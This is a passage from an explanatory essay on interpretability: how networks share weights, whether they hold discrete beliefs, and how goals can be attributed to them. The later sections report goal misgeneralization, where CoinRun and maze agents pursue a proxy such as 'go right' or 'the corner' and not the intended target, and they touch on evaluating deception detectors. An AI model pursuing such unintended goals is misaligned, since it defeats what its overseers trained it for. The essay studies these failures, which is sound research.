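For a picture of a cat with activation vector (0.6, 0.8), the cat part of the weights gives 1 and the car part gives 0, so deleting the car part does not change the neuron's response. Not every way of splitting the weights allows this. If we split them into (1.4, 0) and (0, 0.2), the two parts give 0.84 and 0.16, and deleting either one changes the response.

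Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes all of a network's weights, $\theta$, as a sum of pieces:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

Each piece can involve many neurons and layers. For each input, the method estimates which pieces matter most, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises complicated pieces.

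Braun and colleagues tried this on the network described earlier that applies a ReLU to 100 features with only 50 neurons. The method found a piece for each of the 100 functions, although some pieces also contained part of a second function. It took a lot of computation because every piece was as large as the whole network, and it worked only if the researchers chose well how many pieces to keep for each input.

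Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by using pieces that read a single direction, $v_c$, and write a single direction, $u_c$. A small additional network estimates each piece's importance for the current input, $g_c$, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

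The network's output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore be kept, partly removed or fully removed, while a piece with an importance of 1 has to stay.

Both methods found 100 mechanisms in the weights leading into the 50 neurons. In the weights leading out, the earlier method found about 100 mechanisms, while the later one found a single mechanism that all the features shared. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a badly chosen setting. Their own method also split the output weights into about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on importance too high, but it then reproduced the network's output less accurately. This loss of accuracy is a good reason to prefer the single mechanism, but the split shows that the number of mechanisms found, like the number of dictionary entries, can depend on the tool's settings.

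The same group applied a further version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). This version searches for the most damaging combinations of deletions instead of relying on random ones. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Allowing eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number in use, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting found in sparse autoencoders.

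Many of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. For example, one pair of pieces made several heads attend to recent words, and removing the interaction between the two pieces stopped all of those heads from doing so. If this is typical, heads may be the wrong units for measuring how much two tasks share.

The decomposition is still quite inaccurate. When the researchers kept only the pieces with some importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. It withstood a search for damaging deletions that ran for about 20 steps, but not one that ran for 160.

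Some decompositions contained pieces that still seemed to do two unrelated things, one when the activation vector pointed strongly along the direction the piece read and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that encourages training to split such pieces into ones that each matter less often.

This can't work in every case. In the earlier example, a single weight doubles two opposite features. One could write its value of 2 as 1.5 plus 0.5, but both parts would act on both features. The weight is one mechanism that serves two features, though arguably its only function is doubling.

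### Training networks that share less

Researchers can also try to prevent sharing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

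The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One task was to end a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that it began with. The circuit for this uses one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to distinguish single from double ones. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The researchers found that the circuits were sufficient for the tasks and that deleting them severely damaged performance.

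Small circuits are only indirect evidence that tasks share less. The quotation-mark circuit uses just nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. In ordinary code, some of these components respond only to quotation marks, but others respond to other things too. For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over components that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models.

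*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike weights in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

### Many circuits that pass the same tests

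In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, for a total of over 45,000 explanations of one network.

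A simpler network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. It has inputs $a$ and $b$, three neurons, and the output $0.5 + 0.5h_1 - 1.5h_2 - 0.5h_3$:

| Inputs that are 1 | $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 computes OR if we count it as on when its activation is at least 1, and AND if we count it as on only at 2. Either way, the on-or-off values of the three neurons determine the right output, so both interpretations are consistent.

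Interventions give evidence against both the OR and the AND interpretations of neuron 1. Suppose one input is 1, so the neuron's activation is 1. On the OR interpretation, raising the activation to 2 should not change the output, but the output rises to 1.5. On the AND interpretation, lowering the activation to 0 should not change the output, but it falls to 0.5. It would be more accurate to say that the neuron counts the inputs that are 1.

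Interventions don't always single out one explanation, however. Méloux and colleagues also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in their network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models are much larger and also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

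These counts exaggerate the number of realisers because a circuit qualified if it computed XOR perfectly, even if it contained a smaller circuit that also did. Many of the 85 may therefore not be minimal. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing only the simplest circuits still leaves more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

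They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control a network. For example, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so they predicted that the model would fail on very long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction was useful whether or not another circuit would have led to it too.

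Uniqueness matters more for claims about sharing. In the smoke-detecting network with two copies of neuron 1 (neurons 1 and 2), the minimal circuits for the siren are neurons 1 and 3 or neurons 2 and 3. For the vent, they are neurons 1 and 4 or neurons 2 and 4. A search that found neurons 1 and 3 for the siren and neurons 2 and 4 for the vent would show no overlap, while another could find neuron 1 in both circuits. These results would seem to conflict to someone who assumed that each task had only one realiser, but both searches found minimal realisers. One could count a component as shared only if every minimal circuit for each task contains it, but then neither copy would count, even though both are active in both tasks.

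## Beliefs stored in the same weights

Whatever a trained network knows between inputs must be in its weights, since its activations change with every input. People seem to have standing knowledge too, since someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about them. If each weight helps to store thousands of facts, it isn't obvious that the network has a separate belief about any one of them.

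Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks have no such beliefs, and that if human memory works like those networks, people don't have beliefs either. (Connectionism is the use of neural networks as models of the mind, and eliminativism here is the view that beliefs and desires don't exist.)

### The argument

Ramsey and colleagues argue that when people explain each other's behaviour, they assume that beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

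If beliefs are discrete, a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also affect a person's reasoning while a second, equally relevant belief does not. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough. On the common-sense view, there is normally a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both.

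The next premise is about networks that store information across many weights, have individual neurons that don't stand for anything, and are meant to explain thinking itself rather than the brain's wiring. Ramsey and colleagues claim that no part of such a network corresponds to a single belief, so it makes no sense to ask which belief was active.

If people are networks of this kind, common sense is wrong about something important, but that alone doesn't show that beliefs don't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about the planets, which still exist, whereas phlogiston doesn't. Ramsey and colleagues admit they have no general rule for telling these cases apart. They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief. They argue only that beliefs don't exist if people are such networks, so anyone who is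 certain that people have beliefs can treat the argument as evidence that people aren't.

### Sixteen statements in one network

To illustrate the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 statements about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. Eight inputs encoded the animal and eight encoded the property. These inputs fed four hidden neurons, which fed a single output. After training, the output was above 0.9 for the ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for the six false ones. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither statement was in its training data.

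The task is impossible without hidden neurons. If the output depended only on a weighted sum of the inputs, the score for each statement would be a number for the animal, $s$, plus a number for the property, $p$. Four of the statements would then have to satisfy

$$(s_{\text{dogs}} + p_{\text{fleas}}) + (s_{\text{fish}} + p_{\text{fins}}) = (s_{\text{dogs}} + p_{\text{fins}}) + (s_{\text{fish}} + p_{\text{fleas}})$$

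Both statements on the left are true and both on the right are false, so the left side would have to be larger. The hidden neurons must therefore respond to combinations of animals and properties, and the network has only four of them for 16 statements. Ramsey and colleagues report that many weights and hidden neurons contribute to every answer.

They then trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth statement. In older models of memory, with a separate node for each proposition, one could add a statement by adding a node. But the two networks differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues found no particular difference that stood for the fact about eggs. They concluded that the countless possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" need not share anything that one could describe in terms of weights. According to common sense, however, people who believe that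 dogs have fur form a group about which one can generalise.

I think this comparison proves less than it seems to. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks with different starting weights would probably still differ in many weights after learning the same 16 statements. To find out what it takes to store one more fact, one would have to start from Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the fact and preserves the other answers.

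### Two meanings of "superposition"

Ramsey and colleagues call this kind of storage "distributed", a word that researchers used in several ways. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises a 1991 discussion by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who thought that spreading a representation over many units wasn't distinctive enough, since mental images may also be spread over many neurons and nobody would take them as a typical case of distributed representation. He proposed a stronger condition, superposition, in which the same resources, such as a set of neurons or weights, represent two contents. Superposition comes in degrees, since contents can share some resources and not others. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder describes superposition as a scheme in which a single point in the space of representations represents many contents at once.

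Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than there are dimensions. Templeton and colleagues call this a subtype of distributed representation. The two senses share a history, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites van Gelder alongside Elhage and colleagues' toy models. But features at right angles that share neurons only because their directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes are superposed only in van Gelder's sense.

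Network A's weights are another example. If each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 constants, a total of 73 numbers to store 16 yes-or-no answers. The statements share weights, but it isn't obvious that they do so because the network lacks capacity.

In *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* (2000), Daniel Haybron argues that if there is a problem with citing particular stored information to explain a network's behaviour, it comes from superposition, where the same weights store several pieces of information, and not from distribution, where one piece is spread over many weights. This seems right, because a belief spread over a thousand weights could still be deleted on its own, and so be discrete, if those weights stored nothing else.

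### Which belief did the work

Andy Clark thought one could identify the active belief without finding a separate part for it. According to Stich in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause.

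Stich objects that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose he relied only on his belief about the train. If he hadn't had that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part. Ablation has the same problem in GPT-2, where backup heads take over when a researcher switches off the heads that normally copy the name.

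Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, interpret Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that if the weights that encode one representation are active, every other representation in those weights is active too. They present a network as a counterexample.

A simpler network than theirs shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose a neuron registers "the butler is lying" if its weighted sum is at least 1. Its two inputs are (0.6, 0.8) when Clouseau thinks about the train and (0.8, −0.6) when he thinks about the hotel. When he thinks about both, the inputs are the sum of these pairs. The neuron's weights are (1.4, 0.2), which split into a train part, (0.6, 0.8), and a hotel part, (0.8, −0.6), like those of the earlier neuron for cats and cars.

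| Clouseau thinks about | Inputs | Train part contributes | Hotel part contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| The hotel | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |

The neuron uses both weights every time, but the three possibilities that common sense allows are still different. Stich's objection doesn't apply, because the hotel part contributes nothing when Clouseau thinks only about the train, no matter what else he might have thought about. As with the car part, one can also delete the hotel part alone without changing the response to the train.

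Defenders of the original argument object that the causally discrete features of Forster and Saidel's model aren't truly distributed. A similar complaint applies here, because if one rotates the axes to line up with the two inputs, each belief has its own weight. As with features, whether the beliefs share a part depends on whether the parts are neurons or directions. This is a reason to use the word "distributed" carefully, but it doesn't show that nobody could tell which belief was active.

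A crowded network better supports Ramsey and colleagues. Suppose the neuron has to reach 1 for three considerations, whose inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). To reach 1 for the first two, each weight must be at least 1, which makes the sum for the third at least 1.4, so no change to these weights could remove the third belief while keeping the other two. The network now has more beliefs than dimensions, as in the newer sense of superposition. A larger network might avoid the problem by first separating the three inputs in a hidden layer. Beliefs can therefore share weights and still be discrete, but they may not be discrete if they share too few weights.

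### What common sense is committed to

Other critics object to the premise about common sense, or to what Ramsey and colleagues infer from it. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) grants that people treat beliefs as discrete causes, but denies that a discrete cause needs a discrete part to realise it. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which molecular genetics treats as a single item with a distinct effect. The complex chemical structure that realises the gene probably has no special place in the laws of biochemistry, yet nobody concludes from this that the gene has no effect.

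Egan also points out that children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. There is no evidence that they have a view on whether beliefs occupy separate parts of the brain, and adults don't seem to share one either. She thinks that on the common-sense view, beliefs need only be internal states with the right causes and effects. That view could still turn out to be false, for instance if Martians were moving people's bodies by remote control.

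Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, similarly hold that common-sense psychology is a purely functional theory. They admit that any theory can be radically mistaken, and that this one is false of the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs. But they think its functional character makes the evidence that people satisfy it unusually strong. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, adds that a good higher-level description can group physically very different mechanisms. This convincingly answers the comparison of Networks A and B. A thermostat with a metal strip and one with a transistor can both turn on the heating, so two networks can presumably both store "Dogs have fur" without similar weights.

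This reply answers the Clouseau case less completely. Common sense may not include an account of what makes it true that he relied on his belief about the train, but if it is true, something about his brain must make it so. A theory that doesn't specify a mechanism can still be false of a brain that has no suitable one. In a network that stores many beliefs in the same weights, there might sometimes be no fact about which belief was active. A few such cases would probably be compatible with common sense, since Ramsey and colleagues claim only that these questions typically have an answer.

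Egan also discusses an argument by Martin Davies in which the problem is too little sharing. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and that Elmer is unmarried for the same reason, seems to use one concept twice. Davies thinks this requires a single mechanism behind both inferences. But in a network that Paul Smolensky described, the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a jar, and no exact part is common to all the coffee patterns. Egan replies, as before, that common sense leaves open how people realise a concept, so several overlapping patterns could realise one.

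According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark later denied that common sense needs beliefs to be straightforward causes. To exclude things like remote-controlled bodies, Clark added that a creature with a concept must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept before, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich doubts that his cat could meet the first requirement, but says his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He thinks philosophers should research what ordinary people think instead of guessing. Citing a paper with Ted Warfield, he also says he isn't convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them.

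By then Stich also doubted the last step of his argument, that if the common-sense theory of belief is false, there are no beliefs. If "belief" refers only to something that fits nearly everything common sense claims about beliefs, a few mistakes in those claims are enough to show that beliefs don't exist, but the same standard would also rule out most of what scientists now accept. If the word refers to whatever natural kind it roughly picks out, almost no mistake could show that beliefs don't exist, and phlogiston might turn out to be oxygen. Stich came to think that no theory of reference was correct for such cases, and so that eliminativism was probably neither true nor false. This leaves open the more practical question of whether a network's stored facts are separable.

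### Changing one fact at a time

One way to test whether a network stores several beliefs in the same weights is to teach it something new. In *Superpositional connectionism*, a reply to a critic, Clark argues that the effects of superposed storage show up less in how a network performs a task than in how it learns, and in what happens when it later learns another task. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), Robert French had described one such effect, the tendency of new learning to destroy old learning, and attributed it to overlap between representations. People can usually learn where the car keys are without forgetting anything else, and Ramsey and colleagues mention this as an objection to networks like theirs as models of human memory.

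Model editing is an attempt to change a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it on everything else. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses the best-known example, a 2022 study of the model GPT-J by Meng and colleagues. GPT-J normally completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in which they corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and then restored activations at different layers. Restoring those in a middle layer did the most to bring back "Paris", apart from those in the last layer before the output, where an effect is expected.

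Researchers can then adjust the weights of that layer so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. This advice is better evidence of a changed belief than the new answer alone, because a real belief affects more than the answer to one question. Egan makes a related point about forgetting. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone, so it is doubtful that even people gain and lose beliefs strictly one at a time. An edit that changed only one answer would therefore be less like a change of belief.

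But the edits don't spread as far as one would expect. Chalmers notes that the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". He also reports that such representations seem to depend on words rather than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled separately. The edit may have changed what the model associates with a phrase without giving it a belief about the tower. Haller and colleagues found that unfamiliar wording blurs the separation between true and false statements, which fits this interpretation. Still, these failures don't prove that the model lacks the belief, since Henry could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom.

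Causal tracing also tests only half of what discreteness requires. It can show that a layer matters for the fact about the Eiffel Tower, but the same layer might matter equally for thousands of other facts. To test whether the fact is discrete, researchers would also have to check that an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Finding a part of the weights that is idle whenever the fact is irrelevant would be even stronger evidence.

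Recent methods for splitting weights come closer to this. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' 2026 decomposition of a language model, many pieces of the weights overlapped in the same attention heads, but most of these pieces were inactive at any given time. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that finding such hidden order in a network would seriously undermine their argument. They compared it to a word processor that scatters a sentence over many memory addresses but still lets one erase that sentence alone.

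The decomposition is only a partial discovery of that kind. It suggests that a network can have separable mechanisms in shared weights, but the method is still inaccurate, and a mechanism for attending to recent words isn't a belief. To answer the eliminativist, someone would need to find pieces that store individual facts, and show that removing one removes that fact and its obvious consequences but little else.

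### From concepts to propositions

Even a complete list of the concepts active in a model wouldn't be enough to determine what it believes. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, a research programme that tries to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions. This requires finding both the proposition and the attitude, since a system might believe something, want it or merely suppose it.

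Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional ones. A network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues had considered whether beliefs could be activation patterns or dispositions to produce them. They rejected activation patterns because a network has only one at a time and it soon disappears, whereas people have many beliefs even when they aren't using them. A disposition to produce a certain pattern lasts, but they argued that in a network like theirs it is inseparable from all the others. Chalmers's distinction deals with the first objection by recognising two kinds of attitude. The second objection depends on how separable the contents of the weights are.

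For occurrent attitudes, there is some evidence of how a network can represent a proposition without a separate component for it. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which names go with which countries. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. The same four concepts would be active if the two people swapped countries, but the vectors for Greg and Italy share values in a part of the activation space called the binding subspace only when the text puts Greg in Italy. If this is right, "Greg lives in Italy" has no direction of its own and is realised by a relation between two vectors. Each vector could also help to realise other propositions about Greg or Italy.

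The long-term aim of Chalmers's programme is a "thought log", a running record of the system's most important attitudes. He would also like the log to include the reasons for each attitude, with links to the earlier attitudes that helped produce it. Such a log would have to record whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, which is possible only if there is a fact about which he relied on. If Ramsey and colleagues were right about a network, nobody could produce this part of the log for its stored beliefs, however good their tools were.

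A complete log may also be impossible because a system could have infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers notes that a system that believes $p$ arguably also has a dispositional belief in "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. No finite system could have a separate part for each of these beliefs. Egan observes that theories on which the mind stores beliefs as sentences face the same difficulty, and that their supporters usually treat most standing beliefs as dispositions to draw conclusions from the stored ones. A system that stores "Paris is in France" and can reason with "or" needs nothing more to believe that Paris is in France or Greg lives in Italy.

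## Two goals in one mechanism

What someone does depends on their goals as well as their beliefs. If Clouseau believes that the butler is lying, he could arrest him, blackmail him or go home, depending on what he wants. A system has a goal if something in it makes its behaviour vary so as to bring about a certain result. If someone puts a board between a mouse and the cheese it wants, the mouse goes round the board, whereas a ball rolling towards the cheese stops when it hits the board.

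*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt how they choose actions if those actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat fails this demanding standard, because if it were connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would cool the room whenever the room was cold. A network with fixed weights might also fail if its controls for left and right were swapped, although further training would probably correct it. For a network that has finished training, it is more useful to ask how its actions change when the things around it move.

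A component realises a goal only if changing its state changes which result the behaviour brings about. Showing that damage to the component disrupts the behaviour isn't enough, because switching off the neurons that detect walls would stop a maze-solving network from reaching any destination, not just the cheese. A change of destination can also happen without a change of goal. A mouse that still wants cheese will go to the wrong place if it has a false belief about where the cheese is.

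### Why goals are harder to attribute than features

A researcher can test whether a neuron detects cats by showing the network pictures with and without cats. But a goal can be inferred only from how behaviour varies across many situations, and only in combination with beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often uncertain about a system's goals and beliefs at the same time. Several combinations of goals and beliefs might predict the system's behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which is right.

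Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate a model's goals from its beliefs. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a grid, and trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from false beliefs about the grid rather than some other goal. But the reconstruction was imperfect, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

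Some differences between goals can never show up in behaviour. Suppose that a reward function $R$ gives the reward for going from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and that $\gamma$ is the rate at which later rewards lose value. For any function $\Phi$ of the situation, one can define

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ measures how far right the agent is, $R'$ adds reward for each step to the right and subtracts reward for each step to the left. If $\Phi$ is zero once the episode ends, the last step removes the effect of where the agent ended up. The total adjustment then depends only on where the agent started, so the two reward functions favour the same actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a standard model of slightly noisy choice, reward functions produce the same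 behaviour only if they differ in this way or in how they spread an action's average reward over its possible outcomes.

It would be odd to call $R$ and $R'$ two goals, since they always favour the same choices. The harder case is a pair of goals that favour the same choices throughout training but would favour different ones elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well anyone could predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that it acts on a model of the world. By contrast, *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports almost perfect inference of agents' motivations from their behaviour in a navigation task, but less than 50% accuracy for their belief systems. So behaviour can reveal goals very well, but presumably only where different goals lead to different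 actions.

Looking inside a network doesn't necessarily show which of two goals it has. If two targets are always in the same place during training, any activation that tracks one also tracks the other, as with red and fire engines. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that systems can realise the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a pattern in the weights shared by all networks with the same goal, but each network could still have its own internal state for its goal. The result also may not apply to goals of bringing something about, since the tasks only involved classifying data.

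### Four situations

Suppose researchers train an agent on a video game where a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learns to go there. At least four arrangements inside the agent could lead people to say that it has two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end.

| Arrangement | How the agent works | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism with an undetermined goal | It steers towards a single pattern, a coin against an end wall | Separate the coin from the wall. The agent pursues neither consistently, and no intervention removes one pursuit but not the other |
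| Two mechanisms that agree | One part steers towards coins, another steers right | Separate the coin from the end, then ablate each part in turn. Each ablation removes one pursuit and leaves the other |
| One general mechanism with an adjustable target | It steers towards whatever position another part supplies | Supply a new position. The agent goes there, even if going there never earned a reward |
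| One goal as a means to another | It goes right because the coin is there | Let the agent see that the coin is elsewhere. It stops going right |

These arrangements can be combined. Two mechanisms might each supply a target to the same general mechanism, which would then help to realise both goals but would not be enough on its own to realise either. Neuron 1 in the smoke-detecting network similarly contributes to both alarm and containment. The test for a means also depends on the agent's beliefs. An agent that doesn't recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place may go right because it still expects to find one on the right.

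### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with a game called CoinRun. The agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and was rewarded only for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

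The agent's behaviour when the coin was moved rules out a strong goal of getting coins, but it fits both "go right" and "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. Rajcic and Søgaard think there is no general way to tell a goal such as going right from a more detailed version of it, such as going right only when the level contains enemies. In practice, though, any two such goals can be tested if someone can build a level where they lead to different behaviour.

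The agent might also have had a weak second goal of getting the coin, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it.

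So the evidence supports one goal, going right, at least if goals depend on what an agent is disposed to do. If they depend on what training selected, the answer is less clear. Training rewarded going right only because it led to the coin, so one could argue that the mechanism's function is to get the coin, and that it fails at this when the coin is moved.

The training method also used a "critic", a second part that estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. But the critic doesn't choose the trained agent's moves, so its estimates aren't a second goal in the sense used here.

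Training on levels that separate the two targets usually solves the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose one level in a thousand has its coin away from the end, and a coin is worth 10 points. Ignoring coins then lowers the average score by at most 0.01 points per level, so training for average reward may leave the wrong goal in place. But the agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) could be 10 on the unusual level, so training that minimises the worst regret has to account for such levels. In grid-world experiments,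 methods based on regret were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the best policy.

### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

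In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose, always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the decision point, was right 82.4% of the time. The choice therefore depended partly on the layout, and the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carried some other information that affected the move.

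The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers couldn't steer it to every part of the maze this way, and moving the real cheese steered it better, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edit had the effect we would expect from giving the network a false belief about where the cheese was. The results fit a general mechanism with an adjustable target, in which the channels supply a position and later layers steer towards it. The channels would then be only part of what realises the goal, because the later layers' use of the position makes it a target.

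It is less certain that the corner is a second goal with its own mechanism. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the network more likely to head there, and the two changes worked together without interfering. But subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking, so the researchers weakened only one of the two pursuits. To show that there are two mechanisms, they would need to weaken each pursuit while leaving the other intact. A conflict between two goals can be hard to tell from one complicated preference, as with the sleepy child who wants both to build and to sleep.

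More recent work measures such preferences systematically. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, most of them with a second object afterwards. They then offered the agents two objects at a time, in 276 pairings, and gave each object a score such that

$$P(\text{agent picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

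If A scores one point more than B, the agent should pick A 73% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had not used to fit them. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second, even if the second lacked them.

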